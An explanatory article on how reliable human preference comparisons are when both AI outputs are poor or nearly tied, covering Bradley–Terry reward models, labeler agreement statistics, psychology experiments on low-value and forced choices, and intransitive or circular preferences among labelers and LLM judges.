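# Reliability of human comparisons between two nearly equally bad behaviors

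## What a preference label records when both answers are poor

Developers train many AI systems, especially chatbots, on human comparisons. A person (the labeler) sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these judgments moves the system toward the kind of output people pick. Developers don't have to define a good answer in advance, which may be impossible for a poem or a piece of advice. But in the simplest form of this method, the labeler must pick a winner every time, even when both outputs are poor or so close in quality that the labeler can hardly choose.

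Suppose a labeler is comparing two AI answers to a puzzle that asks for the shortest route between two points in a road network. The shortest route has length 5, but one answer gives a route of length 8 and the other a route of length 11. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses these lengths to illustrate how one wrong answer can be less wrong than another. (Its judges were language models, so its accuracy figures do not carry over to people.) The labeler sensibly chooses the route of length 8, and the entry added to the training data consists of the request, the winner and the loser. The entry would have the same form if the answers had been 5 and 8, with one of them correct.

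The gap between two outputs is their difference in quality, while their level is how good or bad they are in absolute terms. If the outputs are routes and shorter is better, a pair with lengths 8 and 11 has the same gap as a pair with lengths 5 and 8, but a lower level. If both routes have length 8 but follow different streets, the gap is zero, yet in a forced choice the labeler must still pick one.

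### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT model, describes the standard method of training on human comparisons. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers that a language model learned to imitate, and then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of many prompts. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an output and returns one number. Finally, the language model answered a set of 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. That step used no human labels, so it could not recover anything the comparisons had failed to put into the scores. Christiano,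 Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had already trained simulated robots and game-playing programs in much the same way, using human comparisons between pairs of short video clips.

Both groups turned comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs, and P is the probability that a labeler picks A. Equal scores give 50%. The further A's score lies above B's, the closer the probability comes to 100%. Training changes the scores so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

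loss = −log P(the output that the labeler picked).

The loss is 0.11 if the reward model gave the winner a 90% probability and 2.30 if it gave the winner 10%.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves that difference unchanged, which is why Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, remark that the scores have no unique solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, likewise states that "only differences of rewards are supervised." The formula predicts that 55% of labels will favor A whether A and B score 5.0 and 4.8 or −5.0 and −5.2. Two good answers and two terrible ones can therefore produce the same labels, the same loss and the same training signal.

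The constant can even differ from one prompt to the next. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, includes a proof of this, and the proof extends to the language model that comes out at the end. Under the usual training objective, the best possible model gives each answer y a probability proportional to

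π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gave to that answer and β sets how heavily training penalizes drift away from the starting model. Raising every score for a prompt by the same amount multiplies all these terms by the same factor. The factor disappears once the probabilities have to add up to one. So the level drops out twice, when comparisons train the reward model and again when the scores train the language model.

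The gap remains after training and can grow. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and their scores are 0.2 apart. With β at 1, the better-scoring answer ends up with 55% of their combined probability. With β at 0.1, another of the values tried in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the odds become e² to 1, or about 88%. These figures are the theoretical optimum, and real training may stop short of them. Still, a slight preference among labelers can become a strong one in the model, even when both answers are bad.

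Preference labels don't set a zero point for reward scores, so engineers choose one by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero because the "position of the rewards is underdetermined by our learning problem." OpenAI shifted the InstructGPT scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero. A score below zero then means, roughly, that an answer is worse than what a contractor would write. This is information about absolute quality, but it comes from the sample answers rather than the preference labels.

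Comparisons give some information about how good the answers to a single prompt are. If someone also compares the route of length 8 with the correct one, the labels together rank both wrong answers below the right one. Because one network scores every prompt, it may also pick up features that bad answers share, though the loss doesn't require it to. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for comparing answers to different prompts as well, which would put the scores of separate prompts on a common scale. Even a common scale wouldn't show the score below which an answer is unacceptable, so labelers have to be asked about that separately. OpenAI's labelers also rated the overall quality of outputs from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about faults such as harmful advice, but the reward model's loss uses only which answer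 won each comparison. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback, almost everyone uses pairs for training and ratings "on the side."

### The arithmetic of small gaps

A 55% preference produces barely more agreement between labelers than chance. Suppose two labelers independently judge a pair of poor answers, A and B, and each has a 55% chance of picking A. Both pick A with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, and both pick B with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, so they agree 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% if they flipped coins. At a 75% preference, they agree 62.5% of the time, which is still low given that three in four labelers favor the same answer.

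Collecting more labels on the same pair will eventually show which output people prefer. In a sample of n labels, the share for output A has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true share. For a 95% confidence interval to exclude 50%, the observed share must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%, so n must be about 1.96² · p(1−p)/(p − 0.5)².

| True share picking A | Gap in scores | Agreement rate | Labels needed |
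|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 50.02% | about 9,600 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 50.5% | about 380 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 52% | about 92 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 62.5% | about 12 |

These counts are lenient, because about half of all samples of that size would by chance land too close to 50% to show which answer people prefer. An 80% chance of detecting the preference requires roughly 780 labels at a 55% preference and 29 at 75%, though the approximation is rough for numbers as small as a dozen. Actual data sets have far fewer labels per pair. Sun and colleagues point out that in reward modeling, any given answer is usually compared with just one other answer, once. In a low-signal comparison, the gap between the two answers is so small that this single label is close to a coin flip. At a 55% preference, for example, it goes against the majority view 45% of the time.

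An average agreement rate does not show how many pairs are near ties. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If the gap in quality were the same for every pair, each labeler would have sided with the majority about 84% of the time. But labelers who always agreed on half of the pairs and flipped coins on the other half would have a similar agreement rate, 75%, and their training data would be very different because half of the labels would be random.

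Low-signal comparisons also have little influence on the reward model. A reward model that predicts 50% for everything has a loss of 0.693 per comparison. A perfect model lowers this to 0.688 on pairs with a true 55% preference and to 0.562 on pairs with a 75% preference, a gain about 26 times as large. Pukdee and colleagues show similarly that the estimated order of two answers is correct as long as the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the gap itself, so a small gap leaves little room for error. They checked this in a simulation of 16 items with known scores, comparing those scores with a second set that kept the order but spaced the items evenly. Even spacing gave clearly higher accuracy when comparisons were few, especially on the pairs that had originally been closest, but the advantage shrank with more data. Small gaps can therefore be learned, but only with many labels and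 only if the labels really follow the formula.

Near-ties are informative about the size of the gap between two outputs, though not about its sign. Suppose 100 labels on one pair split 55 to 45 in favor of A. The estimated gap is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2, so B could well be the better output, but it is quite certain that neither is much better. If 99 of the 100 labels favor A instead, the order is clear, but the estimated gap is 4.6 with a standard error of about 1, and it would have been infinite if the last label had also favored A. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing outputs that are fairly close in reward for this reason. Christiano and colleagues note that ties, where the labeler may report them, carry significant information as long as they are not too common. Later formulas include ties directly. These benefits depend on seeing the split or the tie, because a single forced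 label on a near-tie looks like any other label.

### Four situations behind one label

When a labeler hesitates between two poor answers before choosing one, the answers may be equally good or bad, both may be unacceptable, or the labeler may be unable to compare them or may make a mistake. A forced choice records all of these cases as "A is better" or "B is better." Asking again would distinguish some of them.

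If two answers are equal in quality, a labeler forced to choose should reverse the choice about half the time when asked again, while a labeler with a tie button would press it both times. People do use a tie option when they have one. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 participants chose among bundles of gift cards, all worth £20, and could pick more than one. When offered two bundles, they took both in 16% of cases. Choosing both took longer than choosing one (7.6 seconds versus 5.8), though the extra click may explain part of the difference. These were pleasant options, and indifference may be more or less common between bad ones.

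A label of "both unacceptable" describes the quality of two answers but doesn't show how stable the comparison between them is. A careful labeler asked again to compare the routes of length 8 and 11 will pick 8 again, but may well switch when asked again about two different routes of length 8. If the screen had offered a "both bad" option, the label would have been the same in both cases. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), twenty Malaysian participants marked each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, and could accept several or reject them all. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers won majority approval, so naming one winner would have discarded an answer that most participants accepted. Only one prompt had no answer with majority approval. The study is therefore good evidence of what forced choice hides among acceptable answers. The same logic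 applies to unacceptable answers, but the study can't show how much forced choice hides among them.

Labelers cannot rank some pairs of answers. Suppose one answer rudely refuses a harmless request, and the other complies but invents a source. A labeler who cares about manners one moment and accuracy the next will waver between them without ever thinking them equal. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) studied this with money gambles and over 1,300 participants, who could state a preference, say they were indifferent, or say they did not know. In the main sample, 39% said at least once that they could not rank two gambles, though this happened in only about 3% of comparisons. The 39% rose to 76% when the options were more complex and ambiguous. Participants tended to say they did not know when the gambles were relatively far apart, which would be unexpected if they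 simply meant that the two were tied. When the same people could only state a preference, they contradicted themselves more often. Similarly, *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, found that participants choosing between real goods were generally more consistent in the choices they did make if they could put off a choice at a small cost.

A labeler forced to choose between such a pair may choose differently when asked again, just as with two equal answers. A small improvement to one answer can distinguish the two cases. If two answers are equal and a minor mistake in one is corrected, the labeler should now prefer that one. A similar improvement to the rude refusal leaves the choice as hard as before, because it does not settle whether manners or accuracy should count for more. A "can't tell" label would distinguish such pairs from equal ones.

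Labelers also misread, lose concentration or hit the wrong button, even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues built this into their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the labeler responds at random, however large the gap between the two options. If an attentive labeler would always pick A, this assumption means that 95% of labels go to A and two labels agree 90.5% of the time, so such mistakes cannot explain an agreement rate near 50%. Asking again after a mistaken label would correct it 95% of the time.

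It also matters whether a repeated question goes to the same labeler or a different one. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that each labeler is perfectly consistent and that all randomness comes from differences between labelers. Under that assumption, a 55% preference means that 55 people in 100 firmly favor A and would choose it again tomorrow. The same 55% could come from 100 people who are all undecided. Experiments with repeated questions suggest a good deal of this indecision. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, review an experiment in which 71% of participants changed an answer even though they knew the repeated questions came one right after the other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons.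 The researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better," because the "slightly better" judgments were too inconsistent.

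## Laboratory choices between two unattractive options

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people's choices between two options depend only on the gap in value between them. Psychologists have tested whether choices also depend on the pair's level, which they call its "overall value" and usually compute by adding the two options' values. Most of their experiments used snacks, pictures and small sums of money.

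Such a test needs a measure of the gap that doesn't come from the choices. If researchers inferred the gap from how often people pick one item over the other, pairs with the same gap would have the same split in choices by definition. Experimenters therefore ask participants to rate each item on its own first, or use items with a known cash value. A choice then counts as accurate if the participant takes the item with the higher value. For rated items, accuracy means agreement with the participant's earlier ratings.

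### Snacks, pictures and colored squares

Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity*, mostly found that people are more accurate when both options are good. Two common theories predict the opposite, either because the difference between $11 and $12 feels smaller than the difference between $1 and $2, or because people take less care when they would be happy with either option.

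The researchers ran three experiments with students. In the first, 44 participants rated how much they wanted to eat each of 144 snacks, on a scale from 0 to 10, and then chose between pairs of them. In the second, 50 participants rated 107 abstract images on the same scale and then chose between pairs of those. The third experiment did not use ratings, which may be noisier in some parts of the scale than in others. Its 70 participants learned the point values of 12 colors and then chose between grids of six colored squares, earning points that the researchers converted into cash. Each participant made 270 choices, always between two items from the same third of the value range.

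In all three experiments, people chose faster between higher-value options. They also chose more accurately between them with the images (P = 0.001) and the colored squares (P = 0.004), but not significantly so with the snacks (P = 0.376). Most of the gain in accuracy came from the top of the value scale. Accuracy was significantly worse on low-value pairs than on middling pairs only for the colored squares, and the images showed no sign of a difference (P = 0.998). So even experiments that found an advantage for high-value choices give only patchy evidence that people do badly on low-value ones.

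In half of the blocks, the researchers told participants the value level of the coming choices. Participants then spent relatively more time on high-value pairs, though this was clear only for the images. The announcement also seemed to lower accuracy on low-value pairs, but again the effect was significant only for the images. A labeler who knows that a batch of answers is bad is in a similar position and may take less care.

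Pirrone and Tsetsos (2022), in *On multiple sources of value sensitivity*, objected that people may be more motivated when the options are good, and that grouping choices by level may have encouraged this. In *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos* (2022), Shevlin and colleagues pointed out that an accurate choice was worth the same at every level, so participants had no obvious reason to try harder on good pairs. They also repeated the colored-squares task with 52 people, mixing the levels within every block. Participants were still more accurate (p = 0.027) and faster (p < 0.001) at higher levels. This result largely answers the objection about grouping, but it doesn't settle whether motivation plays a part. Knowing that would be useful for labeling, because a developer can try to raise motivation through pay or instructions.

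### A reanalysis of 40 data sets

Other laboratories had found that accuracy falls or stays the same as the level rises. Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, therefore reanalyzed 40 data sets, including those of Shevlin and colleagues. They included only data sets in which people made forced choices between two options with no time limit, the level varied, and raw data were available for every trial. They started from the literature on overall value, asked for data on two mailing lists, and then searched public archives for studies designed for other purposes. The archives supplied 12 of the data sets, and their results did not differ significantly from the rest.

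For each data set, Pirrone and colleagues ran two regressions, one on the logarithm of response time and one on accuracy. Both used the same two predictors: overall value (the sum of the two values) and relative value (the absolute difference between them). The coefficient on overall value therefore measures how the outcome changes with overall value when relative value stays the same. They then combined the coefficients, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

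| Type of choice | Data sets | Effect of level on log response time | Effect of level on accuracy (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences (food, images, posters) | 21 | −0.046 | 0.029 (P = 0.289) |
| Abstract symbols with learned values | 5 | −0.047 | 0.014 (P = 0.805) |
| Numbers and gambles | 7 | −0.006 (not significant) | −0.019 (P = 0.67) |
| Which of two patches is brighter | 7 | −0.024 | −0.255 (P < 0.001) |
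| All | 40 | −0.035 (P < 0.001) | −0.038 (P = 0.146) |

The coefficients are for a rise of one standard deviation in overall value. A fall of the same size slows people by about 3.6% on average, a small but reliable effect. The average effect on accuracy is close to zero except in the brightness tasks, where people were more accurate on the dimmer pairs.

The preference tasks are the most similar to comparing AI outputs, and their average effect is both small and statistically insignificant, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.08. For someone who is right 75% of the time, a one-standard-deviation fall in level would change accuracy by between a gain of 0.5 percentage points and a loss of 1.5.

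Individual data sets vary much more than this average suggests. In the image experiment of Shevlin and colleagues, the same fall in level would lower a person's accuracy from 75% to about 71%. In the snack data from *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, it would raise accuracy to about 80%. Pirrone and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect versus no effect. Of the 21 preference data sets, 13 favored no effect, five favored better accuracy at high levels and three favored worse, though often only weakly. Level can matter, but its effect has no consistent direction, so a developer would need to measure it on the task at hand to correct for it.

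The brightness result shows that equal measured differences may not seem equal to the person choosing. Pirrone, Wen and Li (2018), in *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making*, give the example of a 1 cm difference in length, which is easy to see between objects about 5 cm long but hard to see when they are about 100 cm long. Some of the 40 studies did not control for this kind of distortion. Ratings of AI answers could have a similar problem, since nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 on a seven-point scale is as large as the step from 6 to 7.

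Researchers can avoid this problem by studying pairs with no gap, although they can then measure only speed, not accuracy. Pirrone, Wen and Li asked 21 people to compare arrays of dots, some of which had exactly the same number on both sides. People responded faster to these ties when there were more dots. The 2025 reanalysis found the same pattern in the data sets with enough exact ties (b = −0.042). Response time is therefore a poor measure of the gap when the level also varies. Treating slow labels as a sign of near-ties would probably overcount near-ties among bad pairs.

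The effect on speed doesn't predict the effect on accuracy either. Pirrone, Sala and Evans simulated a model in which evidence for each option builds up, leaks away and suppresses the evidence for the other, until one side reaches a threshold. If the threshold falls over time, choices always get faster as the level of both options rises, but accuracy can go up or down depending on the model's settings. The simulation is preliminary, but it shows how a single decision process could produce the conflicting results.

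### From dull snacks to real losses

The low-value options in these experiments were rarely bad. In the snack experiment, a rating of 0 meant that the participant neither liked nor disliked the snack. Participants could mark a snack "Would Not Eat" if they would rather eat nothing, and Shevlin and colleagues left those snacks out of the choices. They suggest that aversive options might have produced clearer effects at the low end. They also excluded 22 people across the three experiments whose choices were not significantly better than chance, so the results omit the least reliable choosers.

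Experiments with losses come closer to a choice between two bad options. Fontanesi, Palminteri and Lebreton (2019), in *Decomposing the effects of context valence and feedback information*, combined four experiments with 89 participants, who learned by trial and error which of two symbols was better. In some pairs, the better symbol won a point 75% of the time and the worse one 25% of the time. In others, the better symbol lost a point 25% of the time and the worse one 75% of the time. In both kinds of pair, the better symbol was worth half a point more on average. Participants were slower when they could only lose, but just as accurate.

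This experiment directly tests equal gaps at a good and a bad level, and its result agrees with the reanalysis. But the participants saw the result of every choice, while labelers usually don't find out whether a label was right. Feedback may have helped people adjust to the losing pairs. Fontanesi and colleagues model learning as if people judged each result against the average for its pair, so that losing nothing counts as a small success. They also note that in other research, losses made people less confident. If bad outputs have the same effect, low confidence would not necessarily mean that a label is unreliable.

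Results for gambles are similar. In *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses*, 104 people took an average of 1.90 seconds to choose between possible gains and 2.79 seconds to choose between possible losses. Expected value explained 38% of the variation in their choices for losses and 34% for gains. People were also slower with losses in *Distinct encoding of risk and value in economic choice*, taking 654 milliseconds compared with 542 for gains.

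Choosing between monetary losses is very different from choosing between answers that could hurt someone. *Can Sophie's Choice Be Adequately Captured by Cold Computation of Minimizing Losses?* reports an experiment on more emotional choices, in which people chose between two trivial losses, two vital ones, or one of each. Choices between two vital losses took longest, and participants rated them the hardest and most unpleasant. These choices have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether people made them less reliably.

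Part of the slowness may come from the question rather than the options. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, showed people sets of four consumer products and asked them to pick the best in some blocks and the worst in others. People picked the best product faster when the set was attractive and the worst product faster when it was unattractive. This happened in two studies of 30 people each, and again when participants could receive one of the products. A set's overall value did not significantly predict how consistent the choices were under either instruction. Labelers might therefore compare two harmful answers faster if asked which is worse, but these results give no reason to expect better labels.

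The gap between the options had a large effect on consistency in the same studies. The gap between two bad outputs may differ from the gap between two good ones. Labelers may also be less sure how bad each answer is, for instance if both contain errors that take time to check. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, note that choices become slower and less predictable both when options are close in value and when people are uncertain of the values. A smaller gap or greater uncertainty could therefore make labels on bad pairs noisier, even if the low value of both options does not do so by itself.

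### When people can decline to choose

The choices so far were all forced. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, studied what happens when people can decline. In the first of seven studies, 190 students imagined shopping for four kinds of product and could buy, ask for more information or look elsewhere. When the students were offered one model of bookshelf speakers, 62% chose to buy it. When a second model was about as attractive, about half chose to buy either one. When the second model was clearly worse, 69% chose to buy one. Averaged over the four products, adding an equally attractive alternative raised the share of people who declined by 11 percentage points, and adding an inferior one lowered it by 14.

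The first model was equally good in every condition, so poor quality can't explain why more people declined when it had a close rival. In another study, Dhar asked 30 students to think aloud as they considered two equally attractive options. Those who declined to choose made about as many favorable remarks about one option as the other (2.6 and 2.4 on average), while those who chose made more about the option they picked (2.6 and 1.4). In a study of 280 students, letting people take both options reduced the share who declined by 21 percentage points, so many of those who declined evidently liked both.

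These options were mostly attractive, but people also decline to choose because they want neither option. A single opt-out button would record both reactions the same way. If a developer counted every opt-out as a "both bad" label, some pairs of good answers would be marked unacceptable.

A task done just before choosing can also change how often people decline to choose. Dhar asked some participants to rate how each feature affected their interest in an option. The two options then seemed closer in attractiveness, and the share who declined rose by 17 percentage points. Asking participants to put a dollar value on the features instead lowered that share by 15 points, but made no significant difference when one option was clearly better. Some labeling forms ask for ratings of accuracy, tone and other qualities before the comparison. If Dhar's result carries over, such a form could turn a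 mild preference into a near-tie.

Taking away the opt-out can change which option wins. Suppose 30 people in 100 pick A, 20 pick B and 50 decline. A leads by 60% to 40% among those who chose. If the other 50 have to choose and 35 of them take B, B wins by 55 to 45. A would still win if the people who declined split like the others, but they may well not, because a hard choice pushes people toward options that are easy to justify.

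In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, Dhar and Simonson (2003) found that an option that was average in every respect lost share to its rivals when people could decline to choose. The opt-out also weakened the compromise effect, but it strengthened the attraction effect. In the compromise effect, which Simonson had described earlier in *Choice Based on Reasons*, a product gains share when it becomes the middle option in a set. In the attraction effect, adding a third option that nobody wants makes the option that clearly beats it more popular. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) count dozens of demonstrations of the attraction effect.

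These experiments used consumer products, but a labeler may face a similar choice between a bland, half-useful answer and one with a real strength and a serious fault. Forcing labelers to choose could then make the bland answer look more popular than it is. *Rejectable Choice Sets* (Parker and Schrift, 2011) argues that having the option to decline affects how people decide even when nobody uses it. A developer who lets labelers opt out therefore may not be able to remove that effect by counting only the votes that pick an answer.

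## Circular choices among nearly equal options

The Bradley–Terry model gives every output a single score, so its predictions always form a ranking. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. But human choices can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The best-known experiment on this intransitivity used nearly equal options.

### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky asked students to choose between two of these five gambles at a time. Each gamble paid either the stated sum or nothing.

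| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the payoff as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The black part grew by 15 degrees from one gamble to the next. Tversky expected some people to ignore such a small difference and choose the gamble with the higher payoff. The difference between a and e was four times as large, so the same people might notice it and choose e.

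Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a screening session, and the eight whose choices leaned toward this pattern went on to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, they judged every pair of gambles 20 times and had to choose one each time. Six of the eight made circular choices. One of them chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85%. Another participant told Tversky that he took the higher payoff when the difference between gambles was small and the better odds when it was big. Asked whether this might make his preferences circular, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

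The circular pattern depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students a single session with these gambles and two variants. With the original set, 13 students showed the pattern. Only six did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and eight did when he cut the payoff steps to about 10 cents. Making the payoffs closer did not produce more cycles, because the pattern requires one difference that is easy to ignore and another that is not.

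A labeler could use the same kind of rule on three poor answers:

| Answer | Factual errors | Clarity (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Suppose a labeler picks the answer with fewer errors when the error counts differ by more than one, and otherwise picks the clearer answer. Answer A is clearer than B but has one more error, and B is clearer than C but has one more error. The labeler picks A over B and B over C because they are clearer, but picks C over A because A has two more errors. The labeler would give the same three labels tomorrow, so this cycle does not come from indecision.

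Tversky also proved a more general result about people who compare options feature by feature and add up the advantages on each side. With three or more features, their choices are sure to be transitive only if every advantage counts in exact proportion to its size. A labeler who compares options this way but discounts small differences on even one feature will therefore make circular choices among some set of options, though perhaps not among any they see.

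### Telling a cycle from noise

Because people often change their minds about the same pair, researchers define transitivity in terms of probabilities. They write P(A,B) for the probability of choosing A over B, and consider cases where P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 50%.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least 50% too.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities.

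The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions and is stricter, because it fixes the exact value of P(A,C) by multiplying the odds. If P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both 60%, the odds of choosing A over C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so P(A,C) must be about 69%.

Tversky took violations of the weak condition as evidence of circular preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that this doesn't follow. Their example is a professor who always chooses the nearer of two meeting places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and from these buildings the places A, B and C rank A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B from nearest to farthest. Her choices on any single day form a consistent ranking, but over a term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

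Their test asks whether any mixture of rankings could have produced a person's choices. A ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, which leads to the condition

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

Suppose a person's choices always follow a consistent ranking, but the ranking can vary from one occasion to the next. If they pick A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, so they must pick A over C at least that often. Someone who picks A over C only 70% of the time fails this test, even though they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only 50%. Choices can also pass the test while forming a cycle that violates weak stochastic transitivity. A cycle with three equal majorities passes if each majority is at most two-thirds, so a cycle of 60% majorities could come from consistent rankings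 that vary.

Choices can also violate the condition by chance, since each percentage rests on only 20 choices. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore calculated how likely violations of the observed size would be if the person had a mixture of rankings. By this test, only one of Tversky's eight participants departed significantly from consistent rankings. Even the participant who chose e over a in 85% of choices did not (p = .34). The researchers then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 results were significant, both from the same student, and chance alone would produce two or three. The test had reasonable power, detecting 77% of randomly generated violations in simulations.

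Passing the test doesn't prove that a person's preferences were consistent. Someone who goes around the circle in one direction half the time and the opposite direction the other half would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time and pass. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of circular preferences might fit the same data, though they consider this explanation more complicated. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and did find many individuals who violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways.

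Stronger evidence of real cycles comes from lotteries designed to produce them. Suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal chances, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average, but A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, and B pays more than C, and C more than A, equally often. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay the larger sum will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on this principle and found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choice, even after they considered explanations based on noise. People can evidently have circular preferences, but the clearest cases come from options designed to produce them.

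### Consistent labelers, circular majorities

A group can produce a cycle even if none of its members would. Suppose three labelers rank three flawed answers as follows:

| Labeler | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Labelers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, labelers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and labelers 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the two-to-one majorities form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785, and it has the same structure as the professor's three teaching days. If three labelers each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, would produce a cycle.

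*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if no pair is exactly tied, a reward model can reproduce all the majority preferences only when they contain no cycle. More labels would not help, because the cycle comes from disagreement among people rather than sampling error.

Disagreement of this kind occurs when people choose between two bad outcomes. In the Moral Machine, a large online experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car should hit when it could not avoid everyone. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) analyzed cases with one potential victim on each side and described the human votes with a mixture of three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favored sparing children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favored sparing doctors and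 executives over children and pregnant women. A single ranking would have averaged these two opposed moral views. The researchers have not independently checked that the rankings correspond to actual groups of people.

### Cycles in comparisons of language model outputs

Nobody seems to have published how often human comparisons of language model outputs form cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) mentions the lack of a curated data set of intransitive human preferences. Measuring the rate would require labelers to judge all three pairs among three answers, preferably several times, and most preference data sets contain far fewer comparisons. The closest evidence comes from repeated judgments of a single pair. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side again in 17 of 29 cases where they had called one answer slightly better, and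 in 34 of 46 where they had called it much better.

That much noise would produce cycles by itself. Three coin flips form a cycle a quarter of the time. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with one label per pair and A, B and C equally spaced in score, the chance of a cycle is:

| P(A,B) and P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 55% | 60% | 24% |
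| 75% | 90% | 11% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% |

Cycles should therefore be most common among near-ties even if every labeler has a consistent ranking in mind, so finding them there is not evidence that the labelers' preferences are circular.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used two OpenAI models as judges to compare answers from groups of three chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo gave intransitive judgments on 4.0% of prompts when the chatbots differed widely in ability and on 8.5% when they were closely matched. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23% of prompts regardless of the gap in ability, which is close to the rate for coin flips. On more than 96% of prompts, the order of the answers affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's choice in at least one comparison.

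For GPT-4-Turbo, cycles were concentrated where the gaps were small. Some remained on prompts where answer order made no difference, so order effects cannot fully explain them. When Xu and colleagues averaged over all prompts, no three of the 20 chatbots formed a cycle.

Circular choices can have causes other than a small gap between options. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight language models to compare every pair among 50 items, many times over, in each of four tasks. In nearly every case, the violations of strong stochastic transitivity were too large for any single ranking with independent noise to explain. When the task was to choose the more populous of two US cities, the violations clustered around particular cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes treated Denver as the third-largest city on the list and sometimes as the 41st. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated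 strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall. A human labeler who is unsure whether an answer contains a serious error might produce the same pattern, with circular choices involving that answer even when the true gaps between options are large.

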